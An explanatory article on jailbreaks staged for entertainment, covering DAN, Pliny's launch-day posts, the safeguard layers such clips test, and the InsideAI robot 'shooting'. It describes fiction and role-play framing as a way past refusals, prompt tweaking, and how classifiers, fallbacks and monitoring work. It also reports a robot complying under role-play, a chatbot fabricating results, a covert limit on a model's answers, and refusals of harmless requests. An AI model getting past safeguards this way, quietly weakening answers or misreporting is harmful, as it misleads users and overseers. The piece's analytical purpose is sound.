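# Entertainment Jailbreaking as an Informal Public Test of AI Safeguards

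## What is an entertainment jailbreak, and which safeguards does it test?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence system to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are any layers that companies add to limit harmful use. An entertainment jailbreak is an attempt at this that podcasters, streamers, YouTubers or other social-media personalities stage, record or post mainly for an audience. The target is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation.

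In a typical segment, which lasts about a minute, the host asks a chatbot how to open a car without the key, and the chatbot declines. The host then asks for a scene from a heist film in which an old thief teaches an apprentice the same trick. The chatbot writes the scene and includes the method, and the host tells viewers that AI safety does not work.

The chatbot's first reply was a refusal, meaning that it declined the request as it had learned to do in training. The host's new wording was the jailbreak attempt. Presenting a request as fiction is a familiar method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) gives the "DAN" prompt (for "do anything now") as its representative public example, in which the user tells the model to play a character without restrictions. The attempt budget is the number of tries a performer makes before stopping, which the audience rarely learns.

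Such a scene raises three questions: what it measured, what viewers will now believe about the product or AI in general, and what the developer or a government will do about it. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, since a clip that measured very little can still persuade many people.

### The layers between a request and an answer

A commercial chatbot combines a model with other systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists three layers of safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model in *Path to Astra* (2026): refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection that runs offline. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also names access controls. From the user's perspective, something can go wrong in about six places.

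The first safeguard is refusal training, which is built into the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful and harmless requests until it declines the harmful ones, including many that are disguised. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only this layer, with the production safeguards switched off. Depending on the subject, Astra refused 91.5 to 98.3 per cent of a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had written to beat earlier GPT models. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 to 59 per cent, though OpenAI points out that attacks designed against older models will naturally make those models look bad. When refusal training fails, the model answers in its usual tone, with no visible sign on screen that a safeguard has failed.

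The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with the conversation. Users usually don't see it. It may set a persona, restrict topics or repeat safety rules. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classifies safety system prompts as defences that modify the input. When this safeguard fails, the chatbot drops its persona, strays from its permitted topics or reveals the instructions. If a chatbot insults its host, viewers may not be able to tell whether it is disobeying its system prompt or following it. OpenAI reports that Astra now withstands 99.99 per cent of test attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

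Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. OpenAI runs one type on the model's internal activity while it is writing. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the text pauses while a second system checks it, and the answer then either resumes or ends. A working classifier can therefore cut an answer off mid-sentence, which is entertaining to watch, but viewers see no sign when a classifier fails.

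Classifiers also block harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The margin also changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later update after which far fewer benign biology requests set off the classifier, so a refusal filmed at launch might not happen again in the autumn.

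Filters outside the model can block many jailbreaks that work on the model alone. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the request passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a judge finds that the answer serves the harmful goal. One published attack drew harmful answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 99 per cent of goals when the model had no filters, but only 4 per cent of that attack's cases got past the filtering, averaged over six detectors. Another attack worked on 98 per cent of goals without filters, and 22 per cent of its cases got past the filtering. These percentages do not carry over to today's commercial products, because the models are old and the detectors are different, but there is still a gap between attacking a model alone and attacking a product.

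In a fallback, a weaker model takes over the request. When Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude's own apps show a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the performer crops out the label, the audience credits the stronger model with the weaker model's answer.

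Fallback has not always been so easy to see. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells programmers who connect their own software to the model that if the block comes before any text has appeared, the stream begins with the other model's reply and nothing in it marks the change. The usage record at the end does show it. At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit that weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers protested and that the company apologized and promised, about a day after release, to make this limit visible.

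Product filters are part of the app rather than the model. They include age settings, content controls, and anything else a company adds when it builds a service on someone else's system. OpenAI, for example, limits what teenagers can see in ChatGPT, in addition to training the model to treat them differently. A weak product filter becomes apparent when two apps use the same model and one refuses a request while the other complies, so a video of a single app cannot reveal it.

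Viewers don't see the monitoring that happens after a conversation. OpenAI's systems can escalate an account for review, apply stricter blocking to it, or suspend it, possibly long after the recording ends. OpenAI also sets its models to refuse more readily for accounts it considers high-risk, so a performer who has spent weeks trying to jailbreak a chatbot on biology or hacking may be talking to a stricter system than viewers have at home.

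A viewer usually cannot tell which layer of the safeguards acted. Even programmers have to look closely. Bricken and colleagues note that a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier both return the status "refusal", and that the field that distinguishes them is sometimes empty. Red-teamers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses so that they can be fixed. OpenAI tells its outside red-teamers which stage of the safeguards blocked them, because ordinary access to the product does not reveal it. These testers also give OpenAI the full record of each attack so that it can reproduce the attack. An entertainer may share such records too, but the format does not require it.

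A successful answer is a little more informative than a refusal, because every layer that checked it must have allowed it, but some layers may not have checked it at all. The two-stage monitor that OpenAI describes first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and only conversations that do go on to a slower, more careful check. Fable 5's fallback rules cover offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model and a narrow band of AI development. A host who coaxes out a crude joke, a threat or a car thief's monologue is outside all of these areas. The scene with the car therefore tests mostly refusal training, perhaps along with a system prompt, and almost none of the most elaborate safeguards the two companies describe.

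### Four things that people call a jailbreak

A real bypass requires both that the developer meant to prevent the behaviour and that the user's prompting brought it about anyway. Anthropic separates cases in which a classifier simply misses something dangerous from cases in which a user deliberately tricks it. Only the second kind is a jailbreak, though the answer may be equally bad in both. How much harm the answer makes possible is a separate question.

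Much of what looks like a bypass is behaviour the product permits. Performers like to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, but Anthropic says it does not intend to prevent this, since it publishes its system prompts. Its cybersecurity classifiers are also not supposed to block questions about historical software flaws, analysis of existing malware or anything that an ordinary textbook explains. A host who gets Claude to discuss a notorious computer virus has therefore not necessarily bypassed a safeguard.

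Playing a character is harder to classify, because role-play is both a normal use of a chatbot and a way of attacking one. If the host asks for a villainous AI and the model announces that it will enslave humanity, the model has written dialogue on request. If the villain's speech contains working instructions that the model would otherwise withhold, the fiction was only packaging and the bypass is real. The audience matters as well: OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so a flirtatious scene that is a safeguard failure on a teenager's account may be ordinary use on an adult's. (Where the chatbot appears to control a machine, as in a video of an armed robot, one must also ask whether the model moved the machine at all.)

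A clip may also show an ordinary error. Language models state false things fluently, and a chatbot that "confesses" to secret orders or announces that its restrictions are off may have made this up to suit the conversation. OpenAI measures such factual errors separately from jailbreaks, using conversations that users had flagged as wrong. The refusal can also be the error. A locksmith would answer the question about the car, and the developer may well want its chatbot to answer too. In that case, the heist scene only got the host an answer that the chatbot should have given at first. Viewers can't tell from the footage whether the refusal was a mistake, because that depends on the developer's written policy, which few performers read out.

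### What an evaluation has that a performance lacks

Researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test with a defined target, a defined task, a scoring rule and a count of attempts. In guidance for engineers who test AI agents, Anthropic also uses the term "task", and calls the scoring rule a "grader" and each attempt a "trial". It adds the "transcript", the complete record of a trial.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* is a fair comparison for the scene with the car because it used much the same material as the entertainers. The security company's researchers typed well-known jailbreaks by hand into consumer apps, as a performer would.

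| | Unit 42's test | The scene with the car |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 17 web apps, each with its default model, as of 10 November 2024 | "The chatbot", with no version, account type or settings |
| Task | Eight goals, such as producing malware or hateful content | One request of the host's choosing |
| Scoring rule | A tester checked whether the app had produced the restricted output | The host's reaction |
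| Attempts | Five prompts for each strategy, each run five times | Unknown |

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 measured how often each method worked, which a clip can't show. Storytelling, the method in the heist scene, succeeded in 52.1 to 73.9 per cent of attempts, depending on the harmful goal, while the more famous DAN prompt succeeded in only 7.5 to 9.2 per cent. All 17 apps were vulnerable to at least one method. The results are from late 2024, and the products have since changed. Unit 42 also withheld the apps' names, so customers couldn't use the figures to decide which ones to avoid.

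Professional testers also have trouble with each item on the list. The least obvious difficulty is knowing which model is the target. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5's abilities in which the safeguards repeatedly diverted questions to Opus 4.8. On one set of tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent where Fable 5 did the work and 17.6 per cent where the safeguards had diverted it, so the combined score did not measure either model alone. A performer who says only "I asked Claude" also leaves it unclear which model answered.

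There is also no settled way to score a jailbreak. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts existing methods into three kinds: human judgement, which is slow and expensive; fixed rules, such as searching the reply for refusal phrases; and a second language model acting as judge. A search for refusal phrases would count the heist scene as a success because the chatbot had not refused, even if the thief's advice would not open a car. The host is using much the same rule. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports that researchers still lack agreed criteria, and that most of them test only a model's most predictable reply, although deployed chatbots draw each answer partly at random. So the host might have got the method by asking the original question again.

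## Who stages these attempts, and what are they rewarded for?

Entertainment jailbreaking is about as old as ChatGPT. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes how people began filling Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of jailbreaks when OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022. One early example closely resembles the heist scene. According to Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese*, a user in December 2022 asked ChatGPT to play a superintelligent AI that helps a villain shoplift. The chatbot refused, so the user rewrote the request as dialogue, and the character then explained the steps.

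The DAN prompt made this trick reusable, since users could paste in a ready-made character instead of writing a new scene for each request. Zhang (2024), in the BBC report *Dan's the man*, traces the prompt to an American student known in the press only as Walker, who had seen other Reddit users making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one. Zhang, writing in June 2024, says Walker posted the instructions "last December", but that must be a year too late, because Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, report that the first prompt of the DAN family appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Within a month, variants had spread to other forums and to Discord.

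In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, started a website called Jailbreak Chat. He gathered prompts from Reddit and elsewhere and added some of his own. Visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert also had a newsletter with several thousand followers. Albert told Metz that getting a forbidden answer felt "like you just unlocked that next level". The site stopped updating after May 2023.

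Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by the labels that users had given them. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. So the people sharing jailbreaks were mostly amateurs, with a small, persistent core. The researchers looked for written prompts in places where people trade them, so the figures don't show how many people were making videos.

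Shen and colleagues found no new prompts of the simplest DAN type after October 2023, and suspect that OpenAI's repeated fixes were the reason. With the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released that November, about 71 per cent of the jailbreak prompts they tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. The models tested have long since been replaced, but the results suggest one reason why the genre came to centre less on particular prompts and more on the people who write them. A prompt that stops working within weeks is less useful than a person who can keep writing new ones.

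Those personalities now work in several formats. A live streamer's audience sees the refusals too, so the streamer has to make the refusals amusing. The maker of a produced video can cut them or keep one for contrast. On a podcast, a guest jailbreaker may talk for an hour about past successes without attempting anything on air. The launch-day post on X is the shortest format, usually a boast and some screenshots within hours of a new model's release.

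### The woman who dated DAN

The best-known DAN performer was Lisa Li, a vlogger from Beijing living in California. In spring 2024, when she was 30, she began posting her flirtatious voice conversations with DAN on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. She took it on a "beach date" and introduced it to her mother, but had no interest in getting dangerous information from it.

The story holds up, though the press tells it with varying numbers. Sixth Tone gave her 821,000 followers, Jiang, in *Chinese woman goes viral for falling in love with chatbot*, more than 880,000, and Zhang 943,000. These figures are compatible if her audience was growing while reporters wrote about her, and Zhang says that she had gained more than 230,000 followers since her first post about Dan. That post drew nearly 10,000 replies, many from women who wanted to know how to make a Dan of their own. (The outlets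 also disagree about whether she was studying at a university in California or working at one, which matters less here.)

It is harder to say how much of this was a jailbreak. Li did use a prompt meant to get round ChatGPT's restrictions, and DAN swore and flirted in ways she hadn't seen from the ordinary chatbot. But Zhang reports that the version OpenAI launched in May 2024 would respond flirtatiously to certain prompts, so some of the flirting may have been allowed by then. Li also tested DAN once, on one account, by saying she was 14, and it stopped flirting. If that single result is typical, the persona changed how the chatbot talked but left at least one protection for minors in place.

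It is unclear how OpenAI responded. Sixth Tone reported that the company had intervened and banned conversations with DAN for breaking its terms of use. Zhang asked OpenAI whether DAN showed that its safeguards were weak and got no reply. *China's AI Boyfriends*, by Zhang and Lu, reports that after Li appeared on CNN and the BBC, other users with AI partners attacked her for exposing their subculture. Several claimed that her interviews had led OpenAI to tighten its policies and change their DANs' personalities. Zhang and Lu don't endorse that claim, and there is a reason to doubt part of it. Sixth Tone gave a lower follower count than the BBC, which suggests that it reported the ban before the BBC's article appeared.

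Breaking a product's rules in public can also advertise the product. Li, for example, told Sixth Tone she was happy that more people had started using ChatGPT because of her.

### Pliny and the launch-day ritual

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, is a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts on X and is the genre's most prominent figure. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a prompt that got past the model's restrictions.

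He told VentureBeat (2024) that he does this partly because he hates being told that he can't do something and enjoys beating a company's researchers and resources. He also considers content filters mostly futile, wants the public to see what current AI can really do, and thinks that removing its "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He enjoys the output too, and his favourite jailbreak at the time was of Claude Opus because he found the model creative and funny. Asked about money, he said that he did contract work, including some red teaming.

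Pliny also told VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, no company had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. When people complained that a prompt had stopped working, he said, he needed only "a few retries or a couple of word changes". But VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both can be right, because a fix may stop everyone who copies the text while leaving its author able to write another. Whether the jailbreak still works then depends on who is trying and how many times.

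When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Pliny announced his jailbreak in what had become a recognizable style. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reproduces the post, which opens with "JAILBREAK ALERT". In it, he declares OpenAI "PWNED" and GPT-OSS "LIBERATED", and lists four successes involving an illegal drug, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for the same models, but Pliny went straight to the public. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-OSS had resisted jailbreaks about as well as the earlier o4-mini model. Anyone can download GPT-OSS and run it without the classifiers and account monitoring that surround ChatGPT, so jailbreaking it doesn't require getting past those layers. This is consistent with what Pliny told VentureBeat, that the hardest targets were products with limited kinds of input,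 such as voice only, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation.

Pliny can explain himself at length on podcasts. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) featured him and a collaborator, John V, with their voices disguised, in what the hosts billed as the pair's first major podcast. The hosts introduced BT6, a group of 28 hackers that the pair help to lead, and a Discord community of 40,000 members. They also said that the two had turned down work for large companies, and that Pliny had stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic bounty, partly because he wanted the resulting data to be public. On Intelligent Machines, he said that no company had yet built a model he couldn't crack. *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, TWiT's AI-generated, human-reviewed summary of that episode, turns this into the flat statement that every major AI model can be jailbroken.

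That sentence could mean that he has got at least one forbidden answer out of every major model, or that he can get any answer he likes. It could also refer to the model alone or to the whole product around it. The first reading is plausible given his record and would be a fairly modest result. The others would need evidence beyond a podcast conversation. Developers do contest his claims. Anthropic disputed his June 2026 announcement that he had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, as VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reported.

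### What jailbreakers say about their own motives

Pliny's mixture of fun, conviction and paid work is common. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models by hand, in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video and encouraged interviewees to demonstrate an attack live. They then marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and built their categories from those passages rather than starting with a hypothesis.

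The participants included professors, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), a game designer, an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it on their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described losing an hour or two to a question they hadn't meant to ask. Many were also worried. Some worried about misinformation or automated hacking, and one worried that OpenAI's chief executive believed he could keep much more powerful systems under control.

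Outside rewards were secondary, but people spoke about them candidly. Some participants had jobs on company red teams. One without such a job said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned social credit. One person had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. A former improvisational comedian came closest to describing the entertainment jailbreak, saying that the play included publishing the result, watching how people responded and answering them.

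Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, but their study can't show that jailbreakers in general mean no harm. They studied people who shared their jailbreaks openly, they treat good intentions as part of the definition of red teaming, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. One interviewee later joined the researchers to help analyse the data. They deliberately avoid precise counts, using "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for 7 to 13.

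The study's most important limit may be its date. The interviews took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when one participant estimated that the whole Twitter scene was perhaps a dozen active people. Nobody had had time to build a career on jailbreaking. The study is good evidence that people will do this without pay, but it offers little evidence of how someone behaves when their income depends on the next video. The professional overlap has lasted, though. Jamie Bartlett's reporting for the Guardian in spring 2026 includes jailbreakers who also work for AI laboratories.

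### What the rewards select

Even a sincere performer has to choose a target, and the audience's preferences can influence that choice. Early prompt-sharers already focused on the best-known product. On FlowGPT, a website where users had to name the model their prompt was for, Shen and colleagues found that almost 93 per cent of the jailbreak prompts were for the two models behind ChatGPT. This was sensible when most people used ChatGPT, but it meant that weaker systems got little attention. In the same study, Dolly, a small open model that companies could use commercially, answered 85.7 per cent of forbidden questions without a jailbreak. A video about Dolly would be dull because the host would rarely have a refusal to overturn.

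The topics follow a similar logic. The GPT-OSS outputs that Pliny showed off were about drugs, weapons and malware. The games that Inie and colleagues heard about in 2022 included getting a chatbot to explain how to cook methamphetamine, raise the dead and turn the world into paper clips. But in tests by Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks worked best for political lobbying, with a success rate of 85.5 per cent, and legal opinion, with 79.4 per cent, both of which OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. Few people will watch a host trick a chatbot into writing campaign emails for different groups of voters, though a regulator might care more about those emails than about a rude joke.

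Several jailbreakers interviewed by Inie and colleagues saw this mismatch themselves. They doubted that the most publicized outputs, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. One asked who cares if a chatbot says something rude when only the person who provoked it can see. The same person worried much more about an attack that made a website for generating illustrated children's stories display pictures of beheadings. That attack reached people who had never asked for such images, and it didn't require a dramatic exchange with a famous AI.

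A good clip also needs a fast reversal, in which the chatbot refuses and moments later gives in. Pliny and John V distinguish "hard" jailbreaks, which need a single input, from "soft" ones, which work gradually over many turns. Soft jailbreaks may test a safeguard better, but they take longer to watch, while hard ones fit in a short video. A clip can also be much shorter than the attack it shows. Most of the non-professionals in the interview study estimated that a single attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

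New releases attract performers because they are news. Inie and colleagues had already noticed public exposés within hours of each big company's launch, and Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o in about four hours. Early attempts can be useful, since a flaw found on the first day has had little time to hurt anyone. But attention fades quickly. Developers keep adjusting their safeguards after launch, but a performer who retests an old trick on the same model six weeks later has little to announce, especially if the model now refuses.

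Unlike performers, people who want to keep using a jailbreak have a reason to hide it. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and users explicitly asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Public jailbreaks are therefore a poor sample of those in circulation, and a month with few new ones on X is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are working.

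### Who else gains from the show

Developers, too, have a stake in these attempts, which give them free testing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts in 2023 and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." He added that the company was considering a bounty programme. OpenAI also told Metz that it might warn, suspend or ban people who kept pushing for content that broke its policies. Developers profit from attention to their products, as one did from Li's. But when a clip makes a product look dangerous, its developer has a commercial reason to call the result minor or mistaken, even though it may be right to do so.

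Security companies sell protection, so they tend to benefit when customers worry. Two examples are Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers tested 17 chat apps in 2024, and Gray Swan, which specializes in AI security. The hosts of Latent Space interviewed Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, and Zico Kolter, who appeared for the company and also sits on OpenAI's board, for the episode *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. Their introduction said that a US export control directive on two Anthropic models had made jailbreaks "the talk of the town", and above it they advertised tickets to a conference for AI engineers. Kolter's two roles show that it can be hard to separate attackers from defenders, or critics from insiders.

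Groups that campaign for stricter AI rules also have an interest in these videos, because footage of failing safeguards supports their case. If such a group pays for a video, it may influence which failures the host looks for and how alarming the commentary sounds. A security firm that sponsors a video might similarly steer the host towards problems the firm can fix. A bypass shown in a sponsored video can still be real, so viewers can't judge the result by who paid for it.

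## How can a viewer tell whether the model itself did what the video shows?

In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI showed a humanoid robot called Max shooting the channel's host, Jason Howell, with a BB gun. The channel presents Max as ChatGPT in a robot body. The video had more than a million views by 21 December (Lam, 2025, *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded*).

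PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* prints the whole conversation. Howell invites Max to shoot him as payback for months of hard labour, and Max laughs and says it doesn't want to. He then threatens to turn off all AI, including Max, unless it shoots. Max answers that it can't respond to hypothetical questions and that its safety features prevent it from harming him. Howell keeps asking whether there is any way round them, and Max keeps saying no. Finally he asks it to role-play a robot that would like to shoot him. Max says "Sure!", and the robot readies the gun and shoots him in the chest.

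The robot video uses the same trick as the heist scene, but the forbidden result is a movement, pulling a trigger, which the word "Sure!" doesn't produce. When a chatbot writes out a method for opening a car, the text itself is the forbidden result, and viewers can read it for themselves.

### From speech to trigger

Several things have to happen between Howell's request and the shot. Software turns his speech into text, or a voice model processes the sound directly. The language model combines his words with any instructions it already has and produces a reply, which a synthetic voice speaks. For the robot to move, something must also produce a command that the software controlling its motors can execute. Later, an editor decides which camera angles viewers see and how long the pauses last.

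Whether the model did what the video shows depends on whether it issued the command for that action. Choi explains in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that, in robots that run on language models, the model translates a user's prompt into code that the robot can execute. Engineers have to build that connection. When Microsoft researchers tried ChatGPT on robotics tasks, they found that it could do a lot but still needed help, including specially structured prompts, written feedback from people and a set of high-level commands, such as one that tells an arm to pick something up without spelling out what each motor does. Boston Dynamics used a similar principle in its demonstration of a robot dog as a tour guide, in which the robot made decisions in real time from a model's output. If Max's builders gave ChatGPT a command for firing the gun and ChatGPT issued it, it is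 fair to say that the model shot Howell, but if ChatGPT could only talk, someone or something else fired the gun.

PC Gamer reports, without giving a source, that a human was helping to send commands but wasn't interfering with the AI's instructions. That description fits two very different arrangements. ChatGPT may have written an explicit order to fire, which the helper only relayed because the two systems weren't connected. Or the helper may have heard "Sure!" and started a prepared shooting motion, in which case the helper decided that agreeing to play a part meant firing a gun.

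RoboHorizon's *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat* claims, without citing evidence, that the scene was staged and heavily edited and that a human controlled the robot remotely (teleoperation). Its one technical argument is that the standard grippers on the Unitree G1, the robot in the video, aren't designed for aiming and operating a weapon. But a human pilot would have had to use the same hands, so the argument, if it works at all, counts against the robot having fired the gun under anyone's control. RoboHorizon itself also mentions that buyers can choose more dexterous hands.

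RoboHorizon could still be right about the pilot, because remote control is common in robot demonstrations. In October 2026, Faraday Future introduced an $89,000 humanoid to visitors in a Brooklyn park while a person controlled it remotely, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). People steer the G1 this way too. Notebookcheck's *Reddit laughs as humanoid robot kicks its trainer between the legs* describes an accident during a teleoperation session with one. Other manufacturers began adding "no teleoperation" to their videos after viewers noticed that a person just off-screen was controlling Tesla's Optimus in a clip posted by Elon Musk, according to Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit*.

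A human shape makes this harder for viewers to keep in mind. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), the robotics researcher Jonathan Hurst says people assume a robot that looks like a person can do whatever a person could. Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that viewers should doubt a robot is acting on its own unless a company or research paper explicitly says it is. He also recommends checking the playback speed, since robots are usually slow. Max fires almost as soon as it agrees, which looks suspicious, but an editor can remove a pause and a robot can run a prepared motion quickly.

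The channel's own account, as far as it is known, doesn't settle whether the model itself fired the shot. Bizz Buzz's *AI Robot Shoots Creator After Role-Play Request Sparks Big Alarm* (2025) reports that Howell says at the start of the test that the shot would be an output of the AI, not an independent decision by the robot. This attributes the decision to ChatGPT rather than to the robot's own software. But "output" could mean either a firing command or the word "Sure!" followed by someone pressing a button.

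The channel's descriptions of other videos don't explain how the robot receives its commands either. Video Highlight's *ChatGPT in a kids robot does exactly what experts warned* reproduces one that lists the models as ChatGPT, Deepseek, Grok and "Jailbroken AI". Tax Heal's *AI buys robot and car, does exactly what experts warned* (2026) contains another, apparently also from InsideAI, that identifies Max's body as a Unitree G1. The separate entry for "Jailbroken AI" suggests that the channel sometimes uses a system whose restrictions someone has already removed, so a viewer needs to know which system is speaking in each scene.

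The press accounts of the shooting leave open which version of ChatGPT Howell used, what instructions it had, whether it had any means of firing the gun, and how many times the crew filmed the scene.

### Four explanations for one shot

Four explanations fit what viewers saw, and different records would rule them out.

| Explanation | Record that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model decided to fire | A command log showing that the model issued no order to fire, or had no such order available |
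| The model only produced words, and a person or script fired | A log with times, in which the model's own order goes to the robot with no human step or scripted trigger in between |
| Someone prepared the persona so that Max would shoot | The full instructions, saved memories and earlier conversation, with nothing in them that sets up the shooting |
| The edit joined separate takes | One uncut recording with Howell and the robot in the same frame |

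The explanations can overlap. For example, a model with a prepared persona might have said "Sure!" in one take, and a technician might then have fired the gun in another.

Viewers have focused on the editing. Buckley reports in *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* that some pointed out that the host and the robot never share a shot. The robot could have raised its weapon in one take and a person could have shot Howell in another. Bizz Buzz also describes a change of scene just before the role-play request, which is where the conversation turns. Neither observation proves a trick, since film-makers often cut between angles. A staged scene shows only what its makers arranged, so Buckley is wrong to argue that even a staged scene would show how easily chatbots go off track.

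Max certainly had some kind of persona. PC Gamer describes it as the host's "AI best friend", and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't call people "mate" unless something in the conversation or its instructions encourages it. The persona is harmless in itself, but it matters whether the instructions also told Max to go along with stunts, or to refuse a few times before giving in. Howell had probably asked Max similar questions before, because when it says it can't answer hypothetical questions, he replies "Okay, that's new" and asks whether there has been an update.

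Another unknown is what the model had been told about the gun, if anything. NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* quotes a viewer who asked whether the AI knew it was a pellet. If the instructions described a toy gun and a willing host, the model agreed to a stunt. If they described a real weapon, the same answer would be a serious failure. If they never mentioned a gun, the model was only agreeing to play a character when it said "Sure!", and no safeguard had failed by that point.

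Viewers can't rely on Max's own statements to answer this, because chatbots readily make things up. In another viral clip, a TikTok creator called Husk asked ChatGPT to time his run and jogged for a few seconds. ChatGPT told him he had run for ten minutes and twelve seconds, although it had no timer, according to The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature*. Max's claim that its safety features prevent it from causing harm is likewise weak evidence that any such feature controlled the gun.

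However, researchers have made robots misbehave much as InsideAI depicts. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how he and his colleagues gave text prompts to several robots that ran on AI models. The robots refused openly malicious orders, such as one to hit a person, but complied when the researchers presented a request as film dialogue. In one trial, the researchers got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

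The InsideAI video lacks a record connecting the words to the robot's action, so viewers have to take that connection on trust. An earlier experiment did connect them. The researchers whose work Choi describes built RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting its prompts until they get past another model's safeguards. They gave it the target robot's command interface so that successful prompts would produce code the robot could run. A further model judged whether the robot was physically able to do what the prompt demanded. Within days, RoboPAIR had succeeded against all three systems they tried: a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving simulator. Although these systems are now old, the research makes Howell's version plausible, but it doesn't show that it happened.

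### When the behaviour is a setting or a feature

A video can be genuine and still contain no jailbreak. An engineer known as STS 3D connected ChatGPT to a motorized rifle. Tangermann reported that in the engineer's video, he tells ChatGPT they are under attack from two directions and asks it to "respond accordingly", and the rifle starts firing. He had built the machine to do this. Tangermann later reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that OpenAI found the project violated its policies and stopped it. The engineer had broken a rule about how people may use the product, but he did not have to overcome a refusal in the video. A viewer who compared this clip with the InsideAI one might think it was the more successful jailbreak because the machine obeys at once.

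Other products have a setting that allows offensive output. During a live broadcast, the streamer StableRonaldo turned on "Unhinged" mode in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then produced racist slurs and sexually explicit language that viewers could hear, according to Spilled's *stableronaldo demos Grok Unhinged mode causing AI to output racist slurs*. Spilled says that screenshots show the mode's switch in the settings panel and that the mode exists to remove limits on such language. If so, the streamer did not bypass a safeguard, and the clip shows a feature that xAI chose to offer.

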